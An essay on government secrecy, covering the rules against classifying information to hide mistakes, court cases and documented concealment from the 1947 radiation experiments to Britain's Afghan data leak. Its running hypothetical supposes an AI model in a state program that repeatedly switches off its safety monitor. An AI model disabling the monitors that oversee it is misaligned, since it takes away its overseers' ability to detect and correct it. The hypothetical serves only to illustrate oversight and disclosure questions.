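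Embarrassment can change the decision when the information is harmless. If p falls to one in a million, the expected blame is only 0.0001, and an official with nothing to hide would leave the document unclassified. Classifying trivial information is therefore somewhat better evidence of an ulterior motive. It still isn't proof, because the model omits the time saved and status gained by classifying, and either could change the decision as easily as embarrassment.

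The model also ignores officials who follow the rules out of duty or think the public ought to know. Because p is the chance of blame rather than of harm, a timid official might classify harmless information. The model holds q and S fixed, but an official who hides a serious failure that later leaks might suffer much more than one who needlessly classified a routine memo. Officials who expect a failure to come out anyway may have good reason to disclose it themselves.

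### How compartments keep mistakes alive

A compartment, such as a special access program, is open only to named people, so a mistake inside it can go unfixed even when everyone follows the rules and nobody means to hide it. Suppose that 30 people are on the access list for the monitor the engineer tested, and none of them can work out how the model keeps switching it off. A specialist in another program could, but she isn't on the list. To add her, someone would have to know that she has the answer, and the obvious way to find out is to describe the problem to her, which the rules forbid. Meanwhile, her own program may install the same faulty monitor.

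In the mid-1990s the Moynihan Commission counted about 150 approved special access programs at the Pentagon and roughly 300 intelligence compartments, some with further compartments inside them. Officials had "waived" the normal reporting to Congress for the most sensitive programs. They gave only oral briefings, and only to a few people on the relevant committees, usually the chair and the senior member of the other party. A legislator briefed this way may have no document to compare with what officials say the following year.

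VENONA, the US Army project that decoded Soviet messages about espionage, is the best-known example of how compartments can keep evidence from an agency that needs it. The Army passed the results to the FBI from 1948, but neither told the CIA until 1952. The messages indicated that Communists had thoroughly infiltrated the CIA's wartime predecessor, and the Army and the FBI apparently didn't trust the CIA to keep the secret. Their fear was reasonable, but for years the CIA lacked important evidence about this infiltration. The Soviets had learned of the project in 1948 from an American cipher clerk.

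Moynihan also thought that nobody told President Truman about VENONA, and that Truman therefore kept dismissing charges of Soviet espionage as a Republican invention. This is less certain. The official history that Moynihan quoted says only that no definitive evidence of a briefing has emerged, and that Truman may not have grasped what VENONA was. In *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), a review of Moynihan's later book, Aftergood wrote that some of the information did reach Truman.

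Officials also use compartments deliberately to shut out critics. A former CIA official described a "tried-and-true" way to deal with a critic of an operation, which is to classify the operation and move it into a channel the critic can't access.

### The case for caution

Officials often don't know what harm a release would do, because they rarely know how much a foreign intelligence service has already learned or what it could work out from one more fact. *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2013) reports that a 2008 study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found no common understanding of what counts as damage to national security.

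Some errors are also much worse than others. In his *Vice Chairman's Foreword* to the Moynihan Commission's report, Larry Combest argued that the duty to protect informants is at least on a par with the moral claims of openness. Officials can't take back an informant's name once they release it, whereas they can later correct a mistaken decision to withhold it. This is a good argument for caution about informants, but a weaker one for keeping a failed safety test secret, because people may go on relying on the faulty equipment in the meantime.

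Aftergood, though a critic of the system, wrote that probably very few classifiers knowingly withhold information that should be open. He was replying to Goitein and Shapiro in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011). Senator John Kerry had formed a darker view in the early 1990s, after a committee he chaired reviewed thousands of pages about missing prisoners of war. Kerry said that the documents were secret, more often than not, "to hide negative political information". Neither man had counted cases, and they could both be right, because Kerry was judging motives from the contents of files on one bitterly disputed subject while Aftergood was describing classifiers in general.

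Carelessness can look like concealment, and the White House email that one reviewer censored twice could be an example. Goitein and Shapiro suspected more than carelessness in the secrecy of the files on Guantánamo detainees. For many detainees, the government could find no recorded reason for sending them there, and disclosing that could hardly have revealed an intelligence source. But releasing the files would have weakened the government's public case for the prison. Goitein and Shapiro still conceded that officials might have classified the files by rote.

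Self-interest can also shape officials' sincere judgments. In 1999 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, swore that releasing that year's intelligence budget would damage national security, although the government had released the totals for the previous two years. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission argued that publishing the total would help free the intelligence chief from the Pentagon's control over the money. Intelligence leaders, once the main opponents of disclosure, became its most outspoken supporters. Aftergood attributes this reversal to their changed interests. It may instead reflect Congress's decision to make disclosure compulsory in 2007, since the official he quotes in support of disclosure was speaking in 2010. But the definition of damage is loose enough that officials could honestly have held both views. Aftergood warned against assuming that self-interest is usually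 the main cause rather than a contributing one.

### Telling concealment from caution

Because cautious officials and guilty ones use the same stamp, an investigator has to look for behaviour that caution would not produce.

The most direct evidence of motive is a memo in which officials give their reasons, such as the Atomic Energy Commission's 1947 instruction to classify papers on human experiments that might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Such memos are rare, and finding none proves little. A deputy secretary of state once told senators that officials keep some very sensitive deliberations off paper because written records are more likely to come out. A security reason in a memo isn't conclusive either, because officials can usually devise a rationale for a questionable decision, as Aftergood pointed out.

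Selective release is often easier to find. Suppose a program publishes 24 of its 30 successful tests but only one of its 10 failed tests, or 80 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures. If officials were worried about revealing their test methods, they should have withheld both at about the same rate. Part of the gap could be legitimate, because a failure may show an attacker where to strike. An investigator could allow for this by looking only at failures the program has since fixed. Selective release can also occur within one document. The U.S. government released a CIA report's account of Salvadoran officers' promises to punish abuses, but withheld the report's conclusion that the Salvadoran government was incapable of a real crackdown.

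Classifying information after publication is suspicious because foreign governments have already had the chance to read it, but officials also reclassify harmless information. In 2004 the Defense Intelligence Agency blacked out parts of an already declassified sketch of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, including his taste for scotch and pisco sours. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had his journal cleared with almost no deletions. Weinstein recounts in *The Cult of Secrecy* that government reviewers later cut many passages, including one about taking his children trick-or-treating. Late classification points to concealment only if the information would embarrass someone, and the case is stronger if officials acted soon after a critic had used it.

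Whom officials withheld information from can also help show their motive. A manager who fears foreign spies can still show the engineer's memo to an inspector with the right clearance, while a manager who fears blame has a reason to hide it from the inspector too. When the FBI was wiretapping Martin Luther King, for example, its director, J. Edgar Hoover, decided that the Attorney General did not need to see a Top Secret memo on the results. An official had warned that the Attorney General might reprimand King, which would end the flow of information. But the Army and the FBI also kept VENONA from the CIA, whose officers had clearances, and they had a plausible security reason. An investigator would therefore need to know whether the manager had a security reason to distrust the inspector.

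## Does the ban on classifying to conceal mistakes work?

Since 1972, American presidents have forbidden officials from classifying information to hide mistakes. The ban is hard to enforce because it depends on why an official classified something, and the official can usually point to a lawful reason.

### From Nixon to Obama

Earlier rules dealt with how much officials classified rather than why. According to *Classification Under Executive Orders*, a history of the system, a 1942 wartime regulation directed agencies to avoid overclassification, particularly where it might keep information from the public or Congress. President Truman's 1951 order extended the system to civilian agencies in peacetime and required officials to use the lowest classification level that would protect the information.

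President Nixon issued Executive Order 11652 in March 1972, nine months after newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers. It barred officials from classifying information to conceal inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or department embarrassment, or to restrain competition. President Carter's 1978 order also barred them from classifying information to conceal violations of law.

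President Reagan kept the ban, including Carter's addition, in *National Security Information* (1982). He also told officials who had reasonable doubt about whether information needed classifying to treat it as classified until an authorised official decided, within 30 days. If they had reasonable doubt about the level, they were to use the higher one in the meantime. Under Obama's order, officials with significant doubt must instead leave the information unclassified or use the lower level. The ban fitted into both orders with little change because it limits officials' reasons for classifying and lets the president decide how cautious they should be.

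Obama (2009), in *Classified National Security Information*, the formal title of Executive Order 13526, did make the ban broader than Reagan's. Reagan had forbidden only the act of classifying for a bad purpose. Section 1.7(a) of Obama's order also forbids officials to keep information classified, or fail to declassify it, for any of four purposes:

- to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative mistakes;
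- to spare a person, organisation or agency embarrassment;
- to limit competition;
- to block or slow the release of information that national security does not require anyone to protect.

The broader wording matters for the engineer's memo about the disabled monitor. The official who signed the classification guide could not have meant to hide that failure if it had not happened yet. But a manager who refuses to declassify the memo two years later to avoid a hostile hearing would break the rule.

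### The nuclear rule's extra clause

Secrets about nuclear weapons and the materials for them, legally called Restricted Data (RD), have their own statute and their own version of the ban. As of August 2026, the ban is in section 1045.75 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, according to eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (FRD and TFNI are related categories). Older writing cites section 1045.13, where the ban appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* (2014) before the Department of Energy rewrote the rules in December 2018.

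The nuclear ban repeats the four prohibited purposes in Obama's order and adds two more. Officials may not classify information at too high a level to restrict who sees it, or classify to withhold information that bears "solely" on the environment or on the health and safety of workers or the public.

The second addition, the health clause, is also written as a ban on a purpose, but it works differently in practice. To show a breach, a critic mainly has to show what the information is about, because anyone who deliberately withholds a purely medical record has the purpose of withholding it. Showing that an official hid an embarrassment requires showing that the official cared about the embarrassment. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1947 instruction to classify papers on human experiments would have been an obvious target for a challenge under the health clause wherever the papers concerned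 only what had happened to the patients.

The word "solely" weakens the clause. If a report that workers at a plant inhaled uranium dust also gives the quantity of uranium the plant processed, it no longer bears solely on their health, and an official could argue that the clause doesn't protect it. Releasing the exposure figures and withholding the production figures would solve this, but only if nobody could calculate the production figures from the exposure figures.

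Under the nuclear rules, officials also start by presuming that information solely about health, safety or the environment is unclassified, and so is the fact that a weapon uses particular safety features. They presume that a weapon's vulnerabilities to sabotage or unauthorised use are classified. A report on a failed safety device could fall under either presumption, depending on whether it describes the danger to people nearby or how a saboteur could exploit the fault.

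Before ruling that new information is Restricted Data, the head of the department's Office of Classification must make sure the ban does not apply. The official must also consider whether publication would benefit the public welfare, and must not classify if there is significant doubt. Obama's order does not require an original classifier to check the ban before each decision. However, new nuclear information that fits the legal definition is presumed secret until the office rules on it, so an official can delay release by not deciding.

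### "In order to"

Obama's order does not say what happens when an official has two motives. The manager in the AI program may fear both exposing the memo to a foreign intelligence service and being embarrassed at a budget hearing. If the ban covers only officials whose sole purpose is concealment, the manager has not broken it. If it covers anyone who would have left the memo unclassified if it weren't embarrassing, the manager probably hasn't broken it either, because the classification guide called for Secret anyway. The manager has clearly broken the rule only if any improper motive is enough.

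Under the strictest reading, the agency would have to publish page two of the memo even if it contains information an attacker could use to disable the monitor. It would make more sense to discipline the manager and keep page two secret. But the agency could then keep the whole memo secret too, by having an official with no stake in the hearing classify it again for a proper reason.

The fourth forbidden purpose, which covers any information that does not need protection, adds little to the damage test. A critic who can show that the information needs no protection has already shown that it fails that test, and so does not have to prove a bad motive.

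The ban is therefore weakest when a failure is both embarrassing and dangerous to describe, which is when people would most want it to work. The Army's report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, for example, was marked Secret although it described crimes. An official can defend such a marking just by naming some damage that release could cause, without denying that the contents are shameful.

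### What courts do with the argument

FOIA gives the ban some legal force. Exemption 1 covers only records that are "in fact properly classified" under the president's order, so a record classified for a forbidden purpose should, in principle, lose its protection. The guide *Exemption 1*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, lists the ban among the grounds people requesting records can use for a challenge.

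In theory a judge considers the agency's decision afresh, but in national security cases judges give "substantial weight" to the agency's sworn statements. If a statement is plausible, reasonably specific and uncontradicted, the agency will probably win unless there are signs of bad faith.

In *People for the American Way Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2006), the foundation sought records of the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance program. It argued that the program was illegal and that the agency was using classification to hide this. The federal district court in Washington rejected the argument. It reasoned that even if the program turned out to be illegal, this would not show that the agency had classified the records in order to conceal a violation of law. The foundation had evidence of the agency's conduct but lacked the evidence of its motive for secrecy that the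 ban required.

Another requester accused the CIA of classifying records about Guantánamo detainees to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. The agency had named five harms that release might cause, including terrorists' use of the records as propaganda. The requester disputed only the propaganda claim, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The court declined to consider the accusation of concealment because the other four harms could reasonably be expected and were enough to support the classification.

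An agency can still lose if it doesn't explain how disclosure would cause harm. In *Cable News Network v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2019), CNN sought memos that the former FBI director James Comey had written about conversations with President Trump. The FBI said that releasing certain passages would harm foreign relations. Judge James Boasberg ruled that an agency must give a logical or plausible rationale for expecting harm, not merely assert that harm is logical or plausible. The FBI had not explained how releasing the passages would cause damage, so it could not withhold them under Exemption 1. CNN won on the damage test and did not have to prove that anyone at the FBI had a bad motive.

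Three cases are too few to show how often the argument fails, but their reasoning would be discouraging for the journalist who requests the engineer's memo. A transcript of the manager assuring legislators that the monitor worked would be good evidence of a motive to hide the memo. But the agency would reply that an adversary could benefit from knowing the monitor can be beaten, and the transcript wouldn't contradict that.

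The transcript might at least persuade the judge to read the memo in private. Judges may do this whenever they are uneasy about an agency's account, and are likely to if there is evidence of bad faith. In a case about the Kennedy assassination, the requester wanted to find out whether the CIA had obstructed the investigation or played a part in the killing. The court agreed to inspect the records, partly because the request sought to expose improper conduct. A judge who reads a memo can check it against the agency's description and may order the agency to release the harmless parts. In another case, a court found that the FBI had blacked out unclassified information in a document about a public seminar.

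But a judge who agrees with the agency that disclosure would cause damage will not then weigh that damage against the public's interest in knowing. Obama's order leaves that balancing to senior officials, and a court interpreting similar language in an earlier order held that the balancing "belongs exclusively to the agency".

### Challenges, appeals and punishment

Inside the government, the engineer could challenge the marking under section 1.8. This is the most promising route for proving a bad motive, because the engineer may have heard the manager worry about the hearing. It is also the most awkward, because the manager may decide the engineer's next promotion and could still remember the challenge, even though the order forbids retribution.

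On appeal, the interagency panel can declassify a document that no longer meets the standard for secrecy, regardless of why it was classified. Appeals are therefore more useful than the ban for releasing information, but a successful appeal establishes only that the secrecy was unjustified and does not identify anyone who hid a mistake.

More directly, ISOO's director can require an agency to declassify information if the director finds that the agency classified it in violation of the order. Reagan's order gave the director this power in 1982, subject to an appeal to the National Security Council. Under Obama's order, the appeal goes to the president through the national security adviser. ISOO also takes complaints from people inside and outside government, but they can complain only about documents they know about.

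Under section 5.5, the penalties for knowing, wilful or negligent violations range from a reprimand to removal. The agency must at least take away the classification authority of anyone who shows reckless disregard for the standards or a pattern of error. Negligence is much easier to prove than intent to conceal, but classifying something to hide a mistake is always deliberate. An agency could therefore discipline the manager for poor judgment about damage without deciding whether there had been a cover-up.

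*Classification Under Executive Orders* says that disobeying such orders is not a legal offence and that the penalties are administrative, up to the loss of a job. The nuclear rules, as written, allow heavier penalties. According to eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), knowing, wilful or negligent misclassification can lead to anything from a reprimand to civil or criminal penalties, where other laws provide for them.

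Goitein and Shapiro found that, as of 2011, no classifier seemed to have lost a job or classification authority for overclassifying, which includes breaching the ban. In late 2025, Harper was still urging Congress to reintroduce a bill that would create consequences for employees who wilfully classify what they should not. An agency might have reprimanded someone without the public knowing, since disciplinary files are usually private. But a punishment does little to deter other officials if they never hear about it.

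J. William Leonard, the former director of ISOO, once tried to get officials punished. In 2010 prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, under the Espionage Act with keeping classified documents. Drake had been in contact with a reporter who wrote about waste and mismanagement at the agency. One of the documents, titled "What a Success", congratulated staff on their work. In June 2011 the government dropped the felony charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding authorised use of a computer.

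Leonard had agreed to be an expert witness for the defence and had read the document. In July 2011 he complained to ISOO, his old office, that nothing in it met the standard for classification, and that officials at the agency and the Justice Department should face sanctions for treating it as secret. He called it the most deliberate and wilful case of improper classification he had seen. In December 2012 ISOO's director, John Fitzpatrick, rejected the complaint, finding that the officials had not violated the order.

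Leonard's complaint was mainly about the damage standard, so it did not directly test the ban on concealment. ISOO may also have been right, given how much room the standard leaves for judgment. Still, few complainants will be better placed than Leonard, who had run the office that enforces the rules, had read the document, and didn't need to prove that anyone was hiding something embarrassing. Someone who suspects a cover-up in a compartment they cannot access has a much harder case to make.

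### Secrecy without classification

Officials can also withhold an embarrassing report without classifying it. A similar ban applies if they label it controlled unclassified information. The 2016 regulation governing that label (32 CFR part 2002) prohibits agencies from using it to conceal illegality, negligence, ineptitude or other embarrassing circumstances. Like the ban on classifying, this ban depends on purpose. It has mattered less because the label alone has never been a legal reason to refuse a FOIA request.

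The Pentagon's proposal to Congress could change that. The draft, dated 25 June 2026 by its opponents, appears among unrelated proposals in the Department of Defense's *Authority to Retain Certain Military Technicians Who Lose Dual Status*. It would let the defense secretary withhold a record after determining in writing that:

- the record is controlled unclassified information;
- it is national defence information whose disclosure would reveal vulnerabilities that, if exploited, would be likely to cause significant disruption or damage to the department's operations or protected programs;
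- the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the harm to the department.

The secretary would have to give the basis for each determination, and the public could see it on request. State and local governments that received such records could not release them, regardless of their own laws. The Department of Defense argued that a uniform rule would reduce complexity and make withholding decisions more consistent.

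Some critics have exaggerated the proposal. Harper wrote that it would exempt all controlled unclassified information, and an editorial in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram warned that officials would only need to stamp a document, but the draft requires more than that. Harper's objection about time is stronger. Classified records are generally due for release after 25 years, while the draft sets no deadline for releasing these records.

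More than 40 groups and individuals opposed the draft in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department’s proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026). They pointed out that controlled unclassified information includes safety reports on military housing and reviews of contractors' performance. They also objected that the secretary would decide whether the public interest outweighed harm to the secretary's own department, which they expected to favour avoiding embarrassment. They argued that the Pentagon can already classify any record that is truly dangerous. That is a fair answer to the claim that the department lacks protection, but relying on classification could also encourage officials to classify more.

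For a state AI program run by the Pentagon, the definition of "vulnerabilities" would matter most. Suppose the engineer wrote an unclassified summary and reported only that the model had disabled its monitor 4 times in 50 trials. That number reveals a weakness, so the secretary could probably withhold it under the new power. The journalist could not ask for a declassification review or go to the interagency panel, because nobody would have classified the summary.

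Congress seems not to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its annual defence bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate committee reported its own version on 15 June, both before the Pentagon sent its draft. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. On 31 July the coalition was still asking Congress to keep the proposal out. In September the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported that the Senate had failed to bring its bill to the floor and that the two chambers would negotiate next. Negotiators could still have added the proposal then, though POGO (2026) did not list it among the issues it was following.

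The Pentagon had already asked for a FOIA exemption for military tactics, techniques and procedures in March 2016, according to POGO, and it made a similar request in 2017. The coalition says Congress has rejected such proposals. Even without a new exemption, the Pentagon took more than 260 days on average to answer complex requests in 2025 and granted fewer than 17 percent of requests in full, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

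An agency can avoid both bans by not publishing. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the department was ending public reports on its weapons tests. The Pentagon said that cuts to its independent testing office would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. Saving money may well have been the real reason, but ending the reports would also let an official hide failed tests without making a classification decision that anyone could challenge.

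### What the ban does achieve

The ban is most useful for giving people inside the system a reason to object. If the manager tells the engineer to mark the memo Secret because of the budget hearing, the engineer can cite section 1.7(a) and refuse, or comply and then file a challenge. Without the ban, the engineer could only argue that the manager had misjudged the damage disclosure would cause, and would normally lose.

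The ban also gives people outside government a ground for appeal, but it is rarely enough on its own. A requester's best approach is to use evidence of embarrassment to persuade a judge to read the record, and then to contest every harm the agency claims disclosure would cause. The Guantánamo requester did not contest four of the five harms claimed in that case.

The ban may also deter some concealment. An official who knows that embarrassment is not a lawful reason to classify something has to find another reason, and sometimes no plausible one exists. Nobody has measured how often this happens. But the ban also makes concealment harder to investigate later. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission could write down that it feared lawsuits and public opinion. An official with the same fears today has good reason to leave them out of the memo and cite the classification guide.

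## What do proven and disputed cases of concealment look like?

The evidence that officials used secrecy to hide a mistake ranges from written admissions to guesswork. In 1947 American officials wrote that they wanted secrecy because they feared lawsuits. In 2023 and 2024 British judges kept a ministry's mistake secret because they thought publicity might get people killed.

A case is "shown by documents" if officials wrote at the time that they wanted to avoid blame or embarrassment. It is "plausible" if the circumstances point to concealment and nobody has given a convincing security reason. It is "disputed" if judges accepted a security reason that critics reject.

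### The radiation experiments

According to the Nuclear Museum, doctors at hospitals affiliated with the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, injected 18 people with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947. They wanted to learn how to use a person's excreta to estimate how much plutonium remained in the body. They did not expect the injections to help the patients.

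The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the program in January 1947. A few weeks earlier, Hymer Friedell, who had been the project's deputy medical director, had recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients, arguing that it disclosed nothing beyond what the declassification guide already allowed. An AEC declassification officer rejected this on 28 February. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes the officer as saying that the report's "coldly scientific" manner would have a very poor effect on the public and that, unless someone had documented the patients' consent, the report could expose the government to a "devastating lawsuit".

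On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood Jr. gave a general instruction to the same effect. *U.S. AEC document* (Valtin, 2012) reproduces his memo in full. Haywood wanted no document released that referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and he mentioned no danger to national security. Staff at Oak Ridge, the AEC's Tennessee site, were to classify such documents as Secret. Three papers already submitted for declassification were to be raised from Restricted to Secret, and staff were to check whether any copies had reached the Commerce Department or other outsiders.

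Haywood exempted papers on treatments that used radioactive materials to help patients. So his rule depended on how an experiment would look. If two papers had the same technical content, one could be open and the other secret, depending on whether the patients stood to benefit.

That year the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, sent letters setting rules for human experiments. The rules required some hope of benefit to the patient and, by November, informed consent in writing. The AEC also used them to decide which earlier experiments it could declassify, so an experiment was more likely to stay secret if the doctors had behaved badly. None of the 17 plutonium injections carried out before Wilson's letters met the rules, and the reports on them stayed secret.

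In July 1947 the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory, Hoylande Young, told the AEC that the laboratory's biology and health directors saw no harm to the national interest in releasing the plutonium reports. The AEC still refused to release them, because the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

The officials have a partial defence. According to the notes in the Advisory Committee's *ACHRE Report*, the rules of 1947 let them mark information Confidential if its release could damage the government, even if it would not endanger national security. Presidents did not limit classification to national security until 1951, or forbid its use to avoid embarrassment until 1972. The Committee also acknowledged that some officials may have thought public anger could endanger national security, presumably by weakening support for nuclear work. But Haywood asked for the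 higher level of Secret, and AEC officials were saying in public that secrecy should be limited to national security.

Officials kept some patients' part in the experiments secret until as late as 1974, which prevented people from seeking redress in their lifetimes. A 1950 report on the plutonium work became the basis for widespread safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971. *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, December 1994) describes another case, in which officials who feared a "shattering effect" on morale tried to suppress a study showing that radiation limits for government employees had been too lax.

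President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee in January 1994, and it published its findings in October 1995, according to the Department of Energy. The government declassified Haywood's memo on 22 February 1994, almost 47 years after he wrote it. For decades officials had said the secrecy existed only to protect national security.

Documents show the motive in this case, but it is harder to say how common that motive was. The Advisory Committee had a database of about 4,000 government-sponsored experiments, and found three cases in which officials had kept information secret to avoid embarrassment or liability and so denied people the chance to pursue grievances. It had examined only some of the 4,000 in detail, so three is a minimum. But the Committee also found that since about 1950 officials had very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people, and it concluded that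 some secrecy about the wider program was justified.

Even this inquiry could not always establish a motive. In the 1950s, officials used cover stories to collect human tissue for studies of nuclear fallout. The Committee found records showing that they were concerned about public relations, but it had trouble finding a security reason, and surviving participants struggled to reconstruct one in 1995. According to the Department of Energy's *Openness in Government*, the Committee also found that the government had not routinely created the records needed to account for secret programs later.

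### The bomber crash behind the state secrets privilege

On 6 October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force first refused to release the accident report because its regulations kept such reports confidential. After the trial judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, formally claimed that the aircraft had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment.

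The judge offered to read the report privately and decide whether it contained secrets. The government refused, so he treated negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court reversed the decision without reading the report and formally recognised the "state secrets" privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit. The justices thought there was a reasonable danger that the report would refer to the secret equipment. The widows then settled for $170,000. The Court could instead have ordered a private reading or let the award stand, as the legal scholar Louis Fisher argued in a book reviewed in the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security* (2006).

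The Air Force opened its old accident reports in 1996. Judith Palya Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, found them for sale online in February 2000 and paid $63 for 220 pages and 15 photographs. She hoped to learn about his secret work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*. She found a reference to removing secret equipment from the crash site, but nothing else about his project. She also learned that maintenance supervisors had failed to install heat shields meant to stop the engines catching fire.

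According to *1948 Georgia USAF Boeing B-29 crash*, investigators concluded that the aircraft was "not considered safe for flight" because nobody had carried out two technical orders. They could not determine for certain what started the fire, but they thought the neglected orders might have made it worse.

Loether and other relatives accused the government of defrauding the courts. In 2003 the Supreme Court declined to reopen the case, and on 22 September 2005 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the accusation. Judge Aldisert (2005) explained in *Herring v. United States* that the families had to prove perjury before they could prove fraud, which meant showing that Finletter's sworn statement could not be read as truthful.

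The argument was about what "its" referred to in Finletter's objection to disclosing the aircraft's "mission or information concerning its operation or performance". If it referred to the bomber, he was claiming that details of how a B-29 worked were secret, and the report did contain such details. But the report contained almost nothing to protect if the word referred to the electronic equipment. The judges thought the first reading was more natural and pointed out that the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s.

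The judges did not ask why the Air Force wanted the report kept secret. Their ruling clears Finletter of perjury but does not establish his motive, because a truthful statement can still be a pretext.

In opposing a further appeal in *Herring v. United States*, the Department of Justice made a better case for the Air Force than the Air Force's critics usually acknowledge. The Air Force had offered, at its own expense, to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members about the cause of the crash. It would be unlikely to do that if it were hiding negligence, although the crew might not have known what the maintenance supervisors had left undone. Government lawyers had also devoted only a few pages of their 1950s brief to military secrets. They mainly argued that the executive could withhold whatever it thought the public interest required, and that airmen would speak more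 frankly to accident investigators if their statements stayed private. The Supreme Court later recognised a privilege for such reports.

The trial court in the fraud case had also found some sensitive content in the report. The report said the project needed an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. It also described the B-29's engine troubles and how the Air Force meant to fix them. A Soviet engineer might have found this useful in 1950, though the general idea of the project was hardly secret. Washington newspapers had reported in January 1947 on a flight to demonstrate remote-controlled bombers.

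Justice Neil Gorsuch sided with the families in his dissent in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), writing that the report held no state secrets, only convincing proof of negligence. The negligence is clear enough, but his claim about secrets is too strong given what the trial court found. Still, the details that court identified hardly justified withholding the whole report. The Air Force might have been hiding its negligence, protecting its accident inquiries or following a habit of withholding such reports. It raised national security only after its first argument had failed, which is suspicious, but the case remains disputed because no known document records its reasons.

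### The Taguba report on Abu Ghraib

In January 2004 an American soldier gave Army investigators photographs of guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq. Commanders appointed Major General Antonio Taguba to investigate the military police brigade that ran the prison, and he finished in early March. He found that guards had committed "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses" between October and December 2003, and that military intelligence officers and other interrogators had asked guards to prepare prisoners for questioning.

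The report was classified Secret and marked to bar foreigners from seeing it. The public learned of its contents only through leaks. CBS broadcast some of the photographs on 28 April. Two days later the journalist Seymour Hersh described the report in the *New Yorker*, and copies were soon online.

At a press briefing on 4 May, a reporter asked why the report was secret, and neither Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld nor General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could say. The presidential order then in force forbade classifying information to conceal violations of law. Aftergood complained to ISOO, and its director, Leonard, began an inquiry into the classification. ISOO does not appear to have published a finding that anyone broke the ban.

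Congress had not been told either. Rumsfeld briefed senators on Iraq hours before the CBS broadcast but did not warn them about the photographs. The senators could receive classified information, so the Secret marking does not explain his silence. Poor judgment would explain it just as well as a wish to hide the abuse would, and he later told Congress that he had failed to recognise the matter's importance.

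The Army had disclosed some of the case, announcing in January that it was investigating reports of abuse at a detention facility and in March that it had charged six soldiers. Parts of the report may also have deserved protection, because Taguba described escapes and weak security at prisons that insurgents were attacking. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had persuaded CBS to delay its broadcast for two weeks, arguing that the pictures could endanger American troops during heavy fighting.

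Myers's argument is the hardest to assess. The photographs probably did help the insurgents, and they were dangerous because of what the guards had done. If anger at a government's misconduct counts as damage to national security, officials have more reason to classify the worst abuses than minor ones. AEC officials may have reasoned similarly in 1947.

None of this explains why Taguba's basic finding had to be secret, since he could have put the prisons' weaknesses in a classified annex. Whoever chose the marking may have wanted to spare the Army embarrassment, or may have copied it from classified documents attached to the report. Concealment is plausible, but no published evidence shows who wanted it. The leak came less than two months after the investigation ended, so the delay was short.

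### Britain's secret leak of Afghan names

In February 2022 someone working for the British Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet outside the government's secure systems. The sender thought it held about 150 entries, but it contained details of roughly 18,700 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. It also identified more than 100 Britons, including special forces personnel and intelligence officers.

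The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook. Journalists soon found out. A classification stamp would not have stopped them publishing, so the ministry went to the High Court. On 1 September a judge issued a "super-injunction", an order that barred everyone from reporting the leak or revealing that the order existed.

The official reason was the risk to life. The government estimated that as many as 100,000 people could be in danger, including relatives, and argued that publicity would prompt the Taliban to look for the list. It secretly created a new route to bring the Afghans most at risk to Britain. By July 2025 about 4,500 people had arrived or were on their way, and ministers expected the route to cost about £850 million.

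Mr Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case, warned early on that people would understandably suspect the government of using the court for censorship. In May 2024 he decided to lift the order. The Court of Appeal overruled him that July because it thought he had underestimated the danger. Chamberlain ended the order on 15 July 2025, after 683 days. He wrote that it had had the effect of "completely shutting down the ordinary mechanisms of accountability".

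He ended it after the government changed its assessment of the risk. Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, had reviewed the evidence for the defence secretary, John Healey. Rimmer concluded that the Taliban were highly unlikely to target people merely for being on the list, partly because they already had plenty of other information. He also thought that the secret relocation scheme and the super-injunction might have made the list seem more valuable.

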